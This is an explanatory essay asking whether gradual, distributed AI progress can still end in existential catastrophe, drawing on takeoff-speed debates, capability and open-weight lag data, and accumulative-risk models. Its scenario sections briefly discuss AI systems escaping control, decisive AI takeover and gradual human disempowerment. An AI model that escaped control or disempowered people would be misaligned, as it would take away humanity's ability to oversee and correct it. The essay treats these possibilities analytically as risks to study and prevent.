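# Whether gradual, distributed AI progress can still be catastrophic, and whether the future can be controlled for good

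## What do "gradual", "distributed" and "catastrophic" mean here?

Researchers who worry that artificial intelligence (AI) could bring about a catastrophe have usually pictured something like a coup, in which one system becomes far more capable than people almost overnight and takes over before anyone can react. Many people who find that picture implausible conclude that we are safer if AI improves in small steps and many companies, governments and users have it, because then no single system can seize the world and people can fix mistakes as they turn up.

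Others argue that the conclusion doesn't follow, because harms could accumulate, people could gradually lose their say over the economy and the state, or competition could lead to a future that hardly anyone wanted. Some of them also argue that no person, state or machine can permanently settle the course of the future. If they are right, nobody can rule out an uncontrolled future, meaning one that competition or drift takes in a direction almost no one would have chosen.

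People often treat three questions as one: whether such a catastrophe is possible, how likely it is, and whether an uncontrolled future would be bad at all. Someone can consistently believe that a catastrophe is possible but not very likely, and that an uncontrolled future would be bad only in some cases.

### Gradual progress can be fast

Progress is gradual when capabilities rise in small steps. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures jumps by extrapolating the past trend and counting how many years of ordinary progress a new advance packs into one step. If scores on some test have risen five points a year and one new system adds fifty, that is a ten-year jump. Choosing how to extrapolate takes judgement, and the choice can determine whether an advance counts as a jump. World output over the last ten thousand years fits a single accelerating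 curve, but *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that the industrial revolution looks like an explosion on that scale.

The same essay uses three inventions to show when jumps happen. Early guns were worse than crossbows and improved gradually through the arquebus, the musket and the rifle. Powered flight arrived abruptly, largely because so few people were working on it that the Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in a row. Nuclear weapons arrived abruptly because a chain reaction physically needs many pieces in place at once, and a bomb that lacks one of them is mostly useless. AI is too valuable for the world to neglect it as it neglected flight, so the case for a sudden jump has to show that AI resembles nuclear weapons in some way.

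Gradual progress can still be fast. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher or lower than its neighbours but skiing down would still be dangerous. The essay discusses a model by Tom Davidson, who predicts roughly three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs (weighted by economic value) and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. Progress on this path has no sudden jump, but most legislatures would have about one term to respond.

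Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. AI Impacts cites a scale from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, on which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, instead calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, which is closer to the world economy's usual rate, doubling takes about 23 years. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore be extremely fast by ordinary standards, and much confusion arises because the word falsely reassures people.

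*A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows a weakness in Christiano's test, which is that output can jump even when the technology doesn't. Suppose an AI sector grows tenfold every year while the rest of the economy grows at 3%. In the year when the sector goes from 0.1% to 1% of output, the whole economy grows by about 4%. It then grows by 12% the next year and 83% the year after, even though the sector's own growth rate hasn't changed. From here on, "gradual" therefore refers to capabilities, and growth figures count only as indirect evidence.

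### Distributed progress, and the four combinations

Progress is distributed when many developers, states and users hold the capabilities and none of them can overpower the rest, even if some are stronger than others. The opposite extreme is a singleton, a single decision-making body at the highest level that can prevent any challenge to itself. The term comes from *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), whose examples include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a friendly superintelligent machine.

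Pace and spread are separate matters, and all four combinations make sense.

| | Distributed | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| **Gradual** | Firms and states hand one job after another to AI from dozens of suppliers. No supplier dominates, and people's influence shrinks a little each year. | One alliance starts slightly ahead. Each win pays for the next, and after some decades nobody can challenge it. |
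| **Sudden** | Someone finds an algorithm that multiplies what existing computers can do and publishes it. Every developer is running it within a week. | One laboratory's system learns to improve itself and within days outmatches the rest of the world combined. |

A world can also move from one cell to another. Bostrom thought that support for a singleton might build gradually as global coordination problems became more pressing, which would move a distributed world into the upper right cell. He also allowed that all advanced cultures might come to share the same values and so act as one agency, without any of them conquering the others. That case is hard to assign to either column, but we can still infer little from the pace of progress about who will end up in control.

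### Where the reassuring conclusion came from

The habit of treating "gradual" and "distributed" as one thing goes back to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a series of blog posts whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it took over the world. The posts make up most of Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

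Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that improves a set of tools, uses the better tools to improve them again, and keeps the results to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. Engelbart's team showed the public a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but had lost most of its funding by the early 1970s and dispersed without displacing anyone. Hanson concluded that powerful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Hanson also wrote that farming and industry had produced much less lopsided winners than earlier transitions, mainly because information leaked, which "seems to bode well for our future".

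Yudkowsky thought Engelbart was the wrong comparison. He thought it mattered how quickly a competitor could use its output to improve itself further, and Engelbart's feedback loop was weak. In a passage quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, Yudkowsky argued that once an AI rewrites its own algorithms, the process should either stall or accelerate explosively. Steady progress would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

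Hanson also listed factors that determine how far a winner pulls ahead. Leaks, common standards and mutual dependence among suppliers keep the lead small, while a design that depends on a few crucial choices widens it. Such a design also makes jumps more likely, so sudden progress and concentrated power probably tend to go together, though they don't have to.

Ten years later, Christiano (2018) restated the gradualist case in *Takeoff speeds*. The essay argues that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build slightly worse artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and that will already transform the world. Its first sentence contrasts a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous, distributed acceleration, which treats the table's two axes as one. Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three,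 according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Both episodes are in the past. Hanson expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains, but machine learning has long since displaced that idea. We have to judge from current evidence whether AI progress is gradual and distributed.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the case for a view it associates with OpenAI, that a slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast, discontinuous one. *AGI is not a milestone* goes further and rejects the idea of a critical point after which humanity can no longer stay in control, arguing that people who fear a loss of control confuse capabilities with power.

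Gradual, distributed progress may well be safer without being safe, and Christiano never inferred that it is safe from its being safer. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* recounts his description of an AI failure in which there may be no particular moment when people agree that the world has gone off the rails.

### What counts as a catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or to cause the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The philosopher Toby Ord defines the catastrophe itself more briefly, as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

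Neither definition requires that anyone die. Only the first of Bostrom's four classes is extinction. In the other three, humanity stagnates permanently, reaches technological maturity in an irreparably flawed form, or reaches it in good shape and then ruins its prospects. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) likewise lists unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia alongside extinction.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, explain why the broader concept is useful. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth, uses mass surveillance to prevent all rebellion, and lasts for thousands of years until a supervolcano kills everyone. The eruption causes the extinction, but most of the damage came long before, when the regime achieved lock-in, a state of affairs that lasts for a very long time and resists change.

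Permanent disempowerment counts as catastrophic for the same reason. In scenarios of gradual disempowerment, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them there. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts these scenarios with older stories of sudden takeover. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) quotes Kulveit and colleagues, who describe humans at the end of the process as "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". People might still be numerous and well fed, but they could do nothing about it if the future went badly from then on.

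In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) call a loss of influence existential only if people lose meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and have no realistic means of getting it back. Delegation alone doesn't qualify, because it does no lasting harm so long as people can still change the rules, replace the system or take the decision back. They add that calling the loss existential also takes a value judgement about which forms of influence matter.

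The word "humanity" also involves a value judgement. Bostrom uses it to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, whatever its biology, while Sienicki and Sienicki count the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* as the loss of humanity. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argues that the replacement of our species need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if the successors are also intelligent and sentient. Definitions therefore can't settle whether a world that machines inherit would be a disaster or a success.

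The definition of "catastrophic" could rule out gradual catastrophes from the start. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes Ord as taking a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". Read strictly, this includes a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by one AI system, but excludes what Kasirzadeh calls an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms together destroy a society's ability to recover. But Ord also counts climate change that slowly passes a point of no return, so the definition can't be quite that strict.

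One definition that Greaves considers avoids the problem. An existential catastrophe happens between two dates if the expected value of humanity's future falls by more than a fraction α of the loss that immediate extinction would have caused at the first date. The expected value is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their objective chances. Greaves thinks 90% is a natural choice for α and 50% is a reasonable one. If ten successive changes each destroy a tenth of the remaining value, no single change comes near either threshold. But only 35% of the value is left after all ten, so at α = 50% an existential catastrophe has occurred. At α = 90% it takes 22 such changes. Because the definition uses objective chances, it also covers a loss that nobody notices.

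### The two claims

The first claim is that gradual, distributed AI progress is compatible with existential catastrophe. A single realistic scenario would establish this, but each step in it must be one that actual firms, states or voters could plausibly take.

This is much weaker than saying that catastrophe is likely. Careful driving is compatible with a fatal crash, and nobody concludes that careful drivers usually die in one. Sienicki and Sienicki supply a formula that shows where the difference lies. Let E be an existential outcome and C an acute AI-caused disaster on the scale of civilization. Then

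P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C).

Gradual disempowerment without any disaster belongs in the last term, and a forecaster who drops that term is assuming it equals zero. The first claim challenges such assumptions but doesn't quantify the term. Quantifying it would require a probability or, over long periods, a hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe in a given period if none has happened before it.

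To refute the first claim, someone would have to show either that permanent loss always requires a sudden jump or a dominant actor, or that gradual, distributed progress always leaves people enough time and power to turn back. Evidence that gradual progress is safer than sudden progress wouldn't refute it. Nor would a very low estimate of the risk, although a low enough estimate would make the claim unimportant.

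The second claim is that nobody can control future developments once and for all. One good counterexample would refute it, and Bostrom sketched a candidate in 2005. He suggested that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it stop every internal challenge. Defenders of the claim have to explain why such a body would fail anyway, for instance through value drift, a change over time in what the agents who shape the world care about. History can't settle the question, because a regime that has lasted ten thousand years may still fall in the next century. Any refutation has to come from an argument about mechanisms. This makes the second claim harder to test than the first, but the difficulty isn't evidence that the claim is true.

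The two claims are also in tension, because an existential catastrophe has to be permanent and the second claim denies that anyone can make an arrangement permanent. Extinction avoids this problem, since nobody has to maintain it, and so perhaps does a competitive order that no one steers. But if no ruler can settle the future for good, there is always a chance that a world tyranny will end, and if it did, it would not have been an existential catastrophe on a strict reading of Bostrom's definition. Cotton-Barratt and Ord anticipated this and proposed to count any event that destroys a large fraction of expected value. On that definition, a tyranny with a slight chance of escape still qualifies, so someone can hold both claims.

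## Is AI progress in fact gradual and distributed?

The reassuring argument depends on the factual premise that AI improves in small steps and that many parties have it. As of December 2026, this is roughly true, but the steps now come much faster than they did a few years ago, and only a handful of companies are first to make them.

### How fast capabilities are rising

Developers usually train a language model first to predict text (pretraining) and then to do tasks such as solving science problems and writing code (reinforcement learning). In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of how well its models do after pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) concedes that publishing the record shows competitors where OpenAI stands, but thinks the industry urgently needs a common measure of progress for its safety standards.

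The measure is pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". You give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". You do this for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results.

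OpenAI tested its models on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which means it typically gave the right token a probability of 37%. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, or 40%. A model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76, or 47%, so small changes in loss can evidently matter a great deal.

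Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated the speed of progress from these scores in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities. They fitted a line with one bend to the scores, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

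The factor of seven is partly due to how little loss fell beforehand. GPT-4 had already improved on GPT-3.5 by 0.08, as much as the slow part of the line falls in three and a half years, so loss must have been nearly flat for most of the time after that. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little although they came out almost three years apart. Some of this plateau may be an artefact, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o. If it didn't correct for the change, the scores before and after aren't comparable.

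The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a mundane explanation for the plateau and the drop. On this account, OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep stretch should end when OpenAI has finished applying that research.

Capabilities kept rising while loss plateaued, because loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Other measures accelerated earlier and by less. METR also tracks the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a person would take. *METR Time Horizons* reports that this length used to double every seven months but doubled about every three and a half months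 among models from 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three of four measures around the time models that reason step by step arrived.

These broader measures don't show the sharp bend of 2026. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesized in a December note that the discrepancy might arise because models differ in how well they use additional output.

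AI Impacts measures a step in progress by how many years it would have taken at the earlier rate. By that measure the bend is large, because the fitted line fell as far between February and November 2026 as it would have in about five years on the old trend. But the fall was spread over several successive models, so it looks more like a steeper slope than a jump. Progress is fast, but still gradual in the sense that matters here.

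### How AI research by AI could steepen the curve

OpenAI also estimates how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. *Research acceleration* (2026), its November report, estimates that the success rate for tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Estimated success rates varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

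OpenAI had described its method in *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report with the same main title. An AI classifier examines the agents' sessions, estimates how long a person would have needed, and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out sessions with an uncertain outcome. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, so the 46% success rate applies to delegated work and is weak evidence of how much of all research AI can do. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what agents produced.

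*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses the same data to argue against forecasts of imminent superintelligence. By extrapolation from benchmarks, the best models of September 2026 should have finished 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. Naam's central estimate of that task length from OpenAI's internal data is about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. Part of the gap could come from delegated tasks that nobody could have finished, but Naam also finds that the figure from OpenAI's data grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. This is good evidence against the steepest forecasts but weaker evidence against rapid progress, since the success rate on tasks of several hours still doubled in seven months.

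A simple model shows how automated research could speed up AI progress sharply while keeping it gradual. Suppose AI does a fraction *f* of the work of AI research in negligible time, and people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast, which is twice as fast when AI does half the work, ten times as fast at 90%, and a hundred times as fast at 99%. AI's share of the work might rise from 90% to 99% through dozens of modest improvements, and research would still speed up tenfold.

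Bottlenecks could prevent this. By the same formula, if AI gets stuck at 80% of the work, research can go at most five times as fast, however good the agents become at their share. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck, and thinks computing power may hold research back more as other obstacles disappear. New ideas may also get harder to find. The acceleration sustains itself only if each improvement speeds up research by more than the difficulty of the next one rises, and nobody has shown that it does. Bottlenecks can also slow an acceleration without stopping it, which leaves more room for steady progress than Yudkowsky's choice between stalling and exploding.

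AI is probably already speeding up AI research somewhat. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, this means coding agents have more than doubled what individual researchers at Anthropic can do.

It's less clear that this feedback caused the recent acceleration. The blogger nostalgebraist, in a later addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), observes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's only in late 2025. Coding agents weren't good enough in 2024 to explain the first speed-up, so the second may just come from the same advance in reinforcement learning, which reached Anthropic later. Pachocki thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come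 as soon as 2027. If it came after OpenAI had used up its backlog of old research, gw's explanation would no longer be enough.

### How far behind the other developers are

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download, run and modify the models. The lag between these open-weight models and the best closed ones is a rough measure of how quickly capabilities spread.

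Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on an index of test results. As of December 3, 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These lags grow by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out.

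The research group Epoch AI estimated the lag separately for cybersecurity, where wide access is most obviously dangerous. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the best open model in October, GLM-5.3, scored 160, which falls between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157 in March) and GPT-5.5 (162 in April). Some of the scores come from only a few tests. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a July estimate of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

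Test scores may make the followers look closer to the leaders than they are. When Epoch AI gave six models realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and analysing data, the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined tasks. The leading closed models are closer to one another. In October the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied at 169 on Epoch AI's general index, and Google's scored 166.

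All these comparisons cover only public models. OpenAI's loss record includes an internal model well ahead of GPT-6.2, the company's best public model, and Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached a given score earlier in private. If a laboratory uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a public lag of three months is really six months. Outsiders can't calculate the true lag, but it must be at least as long as the public lag whenever the best closed model is still unreleased.

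### Why better algorithms could spread or concentrate power

Whether the lag will grow depends partly on what drives progress. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is below typical public estimates. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

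Kaplan's point about algorithms suggests that capabilities will spread, because an algorithm costs almost nothing to copy and rivals can rediscover it. The start-up Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the compute, for roughly half a million dollars. Published methods and datasets have also improved quickly. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models with published recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

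The importance of compute suggests that AI progress may be concentrated in a few companies. Researchers find good algorithms by running many experiments, and the companies with the most chips can run the most. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Companies can also keep their algorithms secret. So even if many developers can afford to train a good model once they know how, a few may keep finding out first. As AI takes over more of the research, companies will also use compute to run AI researchers, so the advantage of having more compute should grow.

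### Which cell the evidence fits

AI progress is gradual and distributed, which puts the world in the upper left cell of the table. The three leading companies are within a few points of one another, developers in China follow within months, and none of them could overpower the rest of the world. But progress is close to being concentrated (the right-hand column), since the three leading companies are all American and most of the chips are in one country.

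A hidden algorithmic breakthrough could make AI progress sudden. New computing capacity doubles every nine months, according to Bogaart and colleagues, so a much better algorithm could immediately run on an enormous stock of existing chips. A merger of the leading laboratories, or a government takeover of them, would concentrate power without any jump in capabilities.

Power could also concentrate without a jump or a merger. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, argued this in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). The essay assumes gradual progress, with AI resembling the industrial revolution but moving 10 to 100 times faster. It argues that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the entire world of 30 years earlier. Germany in 1939, for instance, would probably have beaten the combined powers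 of 1910. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between four months and three years would give the same advantage. Kokotajlo put the chance that some project would get such a lead at 30% or more.

By this reasoning, today's gaps aren't decisive. Ergo's lag of about six months would be decisive only if the whole world were changing about 60 times faster than in the industrial revolution, and it clearly isn't. A lead in AI also takes time to become a lead in weapons and factories, whereas the historical leads already included both. Kokotajlo later wrote that one of the essay's key arguments was flawed, so the 30% deserves little weight. The essay still makes a good case that gradual progress doesn't prevent a decisive lead.

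The argument is strongest if followers stay the same number of months behind while progress speeds up, because each month then contains more progress. Going by METR's two slopes, a three-month lead in pretraining now represents seven times as much progress as it did in 2025. But followers might use AI to copy the leader and catch up faster as progress accelerates. The evidence on this is limited and mixed. AISI's cybersecurity gap has shrunk since 2025, but the lag at release in Raschka's data shows little trend in either direction. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, and 64 and 175 for the two latest models.

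## How can many small harms add up to a collapse?

Even if no developer ever gains a decisive lead and no AI system could take over a society, many systems could together do enough damage to bring it down. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes how this might happen by contrasting two routes to catastrophe.

On the decisive route, a superintelligent system with a harmful goal acquires computers, becomes more capable, and uses its new capabilities to acquire more. Nothing limits this system the way running out of prey limits predators. Its effects spread everywhere quickly because so much infrastructure depends on it.

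On the accumulative route, many separate systems each damage some part of society. The damage spreads to neighbouring parts, and different harms make each other worse where they meet. Society may partly recover several times, but it gets worse at correcting itself, until an event that it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission of greenhouse gas seems trivial. This route requires neither a sudden jump in capabilities nor a dominant actor, so it could be the realistic scenario needed to show that gradual, distributed progress can end in catastrophe.

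### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh's scenario is set in 2040, when AI assistants and networked devices have spread into almost every part of daily life. She calls it the "perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement.

By then, fakes and personalized propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. People can't tell whether a message comes from a friend. Criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack power grids, while small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Democracies spy on their citizens almost as much as dictatorships do, and many people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American-led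 and Chinese-led blocs with separate technologies and financial systems.

Each problem makes the others harder to fix. A universal basic income could cushion unemployment, but corporations resist the taxes that would pay for it. Citizens resist surveillance, governments respond with more of it, and democratic institutions grow weaker. People who censor themselves are also less likely to report that something has gone wrong, and two hostile blocs are less likely to help each other in an emergency.

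The final trigger is an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order together. In the turmoil, AI systems that used to make minor errors in hospitals and communication networks start to fail more seriously. Governments are too busy with problems at home to coordinate a global response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

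Kasirzadeh's theory is that a modest disturbance is enough to cause a collapse once society has become fragile enough. The trigger in her scenario, a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents, is an awkward example because it would be a disaster today as well. A disturbance that present-day societies routinely survive would illustrate the theory better.

### A model of damage and repair

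Kasirzadeh calls for computer simulations of how the harms interact, and a very simple model already shows the basic mechanism. Let D be the damage to a society, where 0 means none and 100 means complete collapse. Each year new harms add h points of damage, and repair removes

0.5·D·(1 − D/100).

The D outside the brackets is there because a society with more damage has more to repair. The term in brackets is the share of its repair capacity that remains. Repair therefore removes 8 points a year when damage is at 20, peaks at 12.5 when damage is at 50, and falls back to 8 when damage is at 80. All these numbers are invented to illustrate the mechanism, and nobody has measured their equivalents in a real society.

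If h is 12, damage settles at 40, where repair removes as much as the new harms add. The two also balance at 60, but that balance is unstable. Just below 60, repair outpaces the new harms and damage drifts back to 40. Once damage passes 60, repair falls behind, which leaves less capacity for repair the next year, and damage grows until the society collapses. A society at 40 therefore survives a shock that adds 19 points of damage but not one that adds 21.

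| New harm per year (h) | Damage settles at | Collapse begins above | Shock needed to tip it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 10 | 90 | 80 |
| 8 | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| 10.5 | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| 12 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| 12.5 | 50 | 50 | any |
| 13 | no stable level | – | none |

The safety margin shrinks faster as harms increase. Raising the level of harm, h, from 4.5 to 8 reduces the margin by 20 points, and so does raising it from 12 to 12.5. So a new harm can be disastrous even if it would barely have mattered earlier.

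At h = 13, new harms exceed the most that repair can remove, so the society collapses even without a shock. But if h rises to 13 when damage is at 40, damage reaches only about 52 after twenty years and 59 after thirty, then passes 100 in the forty-fifth year. For the first few decades, people would see a slow decline that they could easily mistake for a new normal.

Harms can also compound in this model without directly affecting one another. Suppose the five ingredients of Kasirzadeh's storm contribute equally to the 12 points, so that each adds 2.4 a year. Damage would settle at about 5 with any one of them alone, which suggests a total of about 25 for all five. Together they bring it to 40, because they all draw on the same capacity for repair. Eliminating any one of the five raises the shock that the society can absorb from 20 points to about 48, so people don't have to identify the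 most important harm before they act.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) finds a similar idea in definitions of systemic risk from fields such as finance and nuclear safety, where the failure of a whole system can be worse than the sum of the individual harms. It also warns that several AI models can fail at the same time. Buying from dozens of suppliers offers little protection if their products share a weakness.

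Timing also matters, because a society that could survive either of two shocks alone can still collapse if they come too close together. A society that has settled at 40 will recover from a shock of 15 points, but slowly. If a second shock of the same size arrives within about 22 years, damage will still be above 45, and the shock will push it past 60.

### Two messier scenarios

In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak (2026) groups the ways AI could turn out very badly into categories such as misuse, loss of control and concentration of power. He adds a "hot mess", in which many factors combine and nobody can point to a single cause. Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, guesses that this is the most likely form of a bad outcome. He compares it to the First World War, which became a four-year global conflict that none of the parties had intended.

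In his example, people blame AI for job losses, and public opinion sours, which slows data centre construction. Computing power becomes scarce, so companies reserve it for their most profitable clients, and inequality grows. Terrorists then use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The US government panics and keeps all new models from the public, so only the laboratories and the national security agencies have the best ones. China stops releasing its models openly and starts a secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first.

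In Kasirzadeh's scenario, society gradually loses its ability to repair damage, whereas in Barak's, the attempted repairs cause some of it. Keeping new models from the public is an understandable response to a terrorist attack, but in Barak's scenario it helps start an arms race. His scenario begins with distributed AI and ends with two governments holding the most powerful systems, which illustrates his wider point that protecting against one danger can make another worse.

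Barak thinks AI will more likely than not turn out well, and he considers the hot mess the most likely outcome only among the bad ones. He also describes it as a catch-all for "none of the above" and "all of the above", and a category that broad would have a high probability whatever the underlying mechanisms were.

*Catastrophe through Chaos*, a personal post from 2025 by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes similar tensions over a much shorter period. In its scenario, AI takes between six months and three years to go from transforming the economy to superintelligence, and at least three developers stay within six months of one another. War, misuse, a power grab by a company or a country, and an AI that escapes control all become serious possibilities at about the same time. Companies and governments keep racing because their rivals do, and each blames somebody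 else. Every actor behaves plausibly given its incentives and the time pressure, but they fail to coordinate, and at least one of the dangers becomes an irreversible catastrophe.

This scenario could end in the kind of AI takeover that Kasirzadeh calls decisive. Tension and a lack of preparation would build up beforehand, over a few years at most. Gradual, distributed progress can therefore lead to a decisive catastrophe as well as an accumulative one.

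The assumption that several developers stay close together fits the current evidence. The assumption that earlier accidents would fail to provoke a strong response is less obvious. The post's author argued in the comments that even severe loss of life would look small next to the benefits of AI at the time. A commenter answered that dozens of deaths in a single incident would be enough to raise the alarm. Past reactions to technological accidents don't settle this. The commenter noted that French voters have long accepted the risks of nuclear power, while German and Italian voters have not.

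### AI borrowing as a present case

Kasirzadeh wants separate bodies to monitor different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators track risks that spread between institutions. The financing of AI is already an example of linked weaknesses. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls it "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area is increasingly likely to spread to another.

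According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England expects the big cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before. That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. With chipmakers and data-centre operators included, the industry is borrowing more than some large advanced economies, such as the United Kingdom.

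If AI earns less than investors expect, the losses could spread through many kinds of lenders. Governments would usually step in, but the Bank of England warns that their rising debts leave them less able to respond to future shocks. AI may be making this worse, because the demand for capital to build data centres may be pushing up interest rates around the world. In terms of the model, the AI boom could be adding to potential damage while reducing the capacity for repair. More capable AI has also increased the risk of cyberattacks, and financial firms increasingly depend on the same technologies and providers. The Bank concludes that several of these weaknesses are now more likely to cause trouble at the same time.

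This is good evidence that AI can link weaknesses in different parts of the economy, but much weaker evidence that those weaknesses will lead to a collapse. The Bank of England also reports that stress has spread little between markets so far and that the UK's financial system has been resilient. It attributes much of the rise in interest rates to energy prices and the conflict in the Middle East, which have nothing to do with AI. Even a severe financial crisis would be far from an existential catastrophe.

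### Don't societies usually absorb shocks?

One objection is that societies have repeatedly recovered from wars, depressions and epidemics. Kasirzadeh responds to a version of it by arguing that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any past civilization, so a failure in one region can quickly become global. Her example is COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide.

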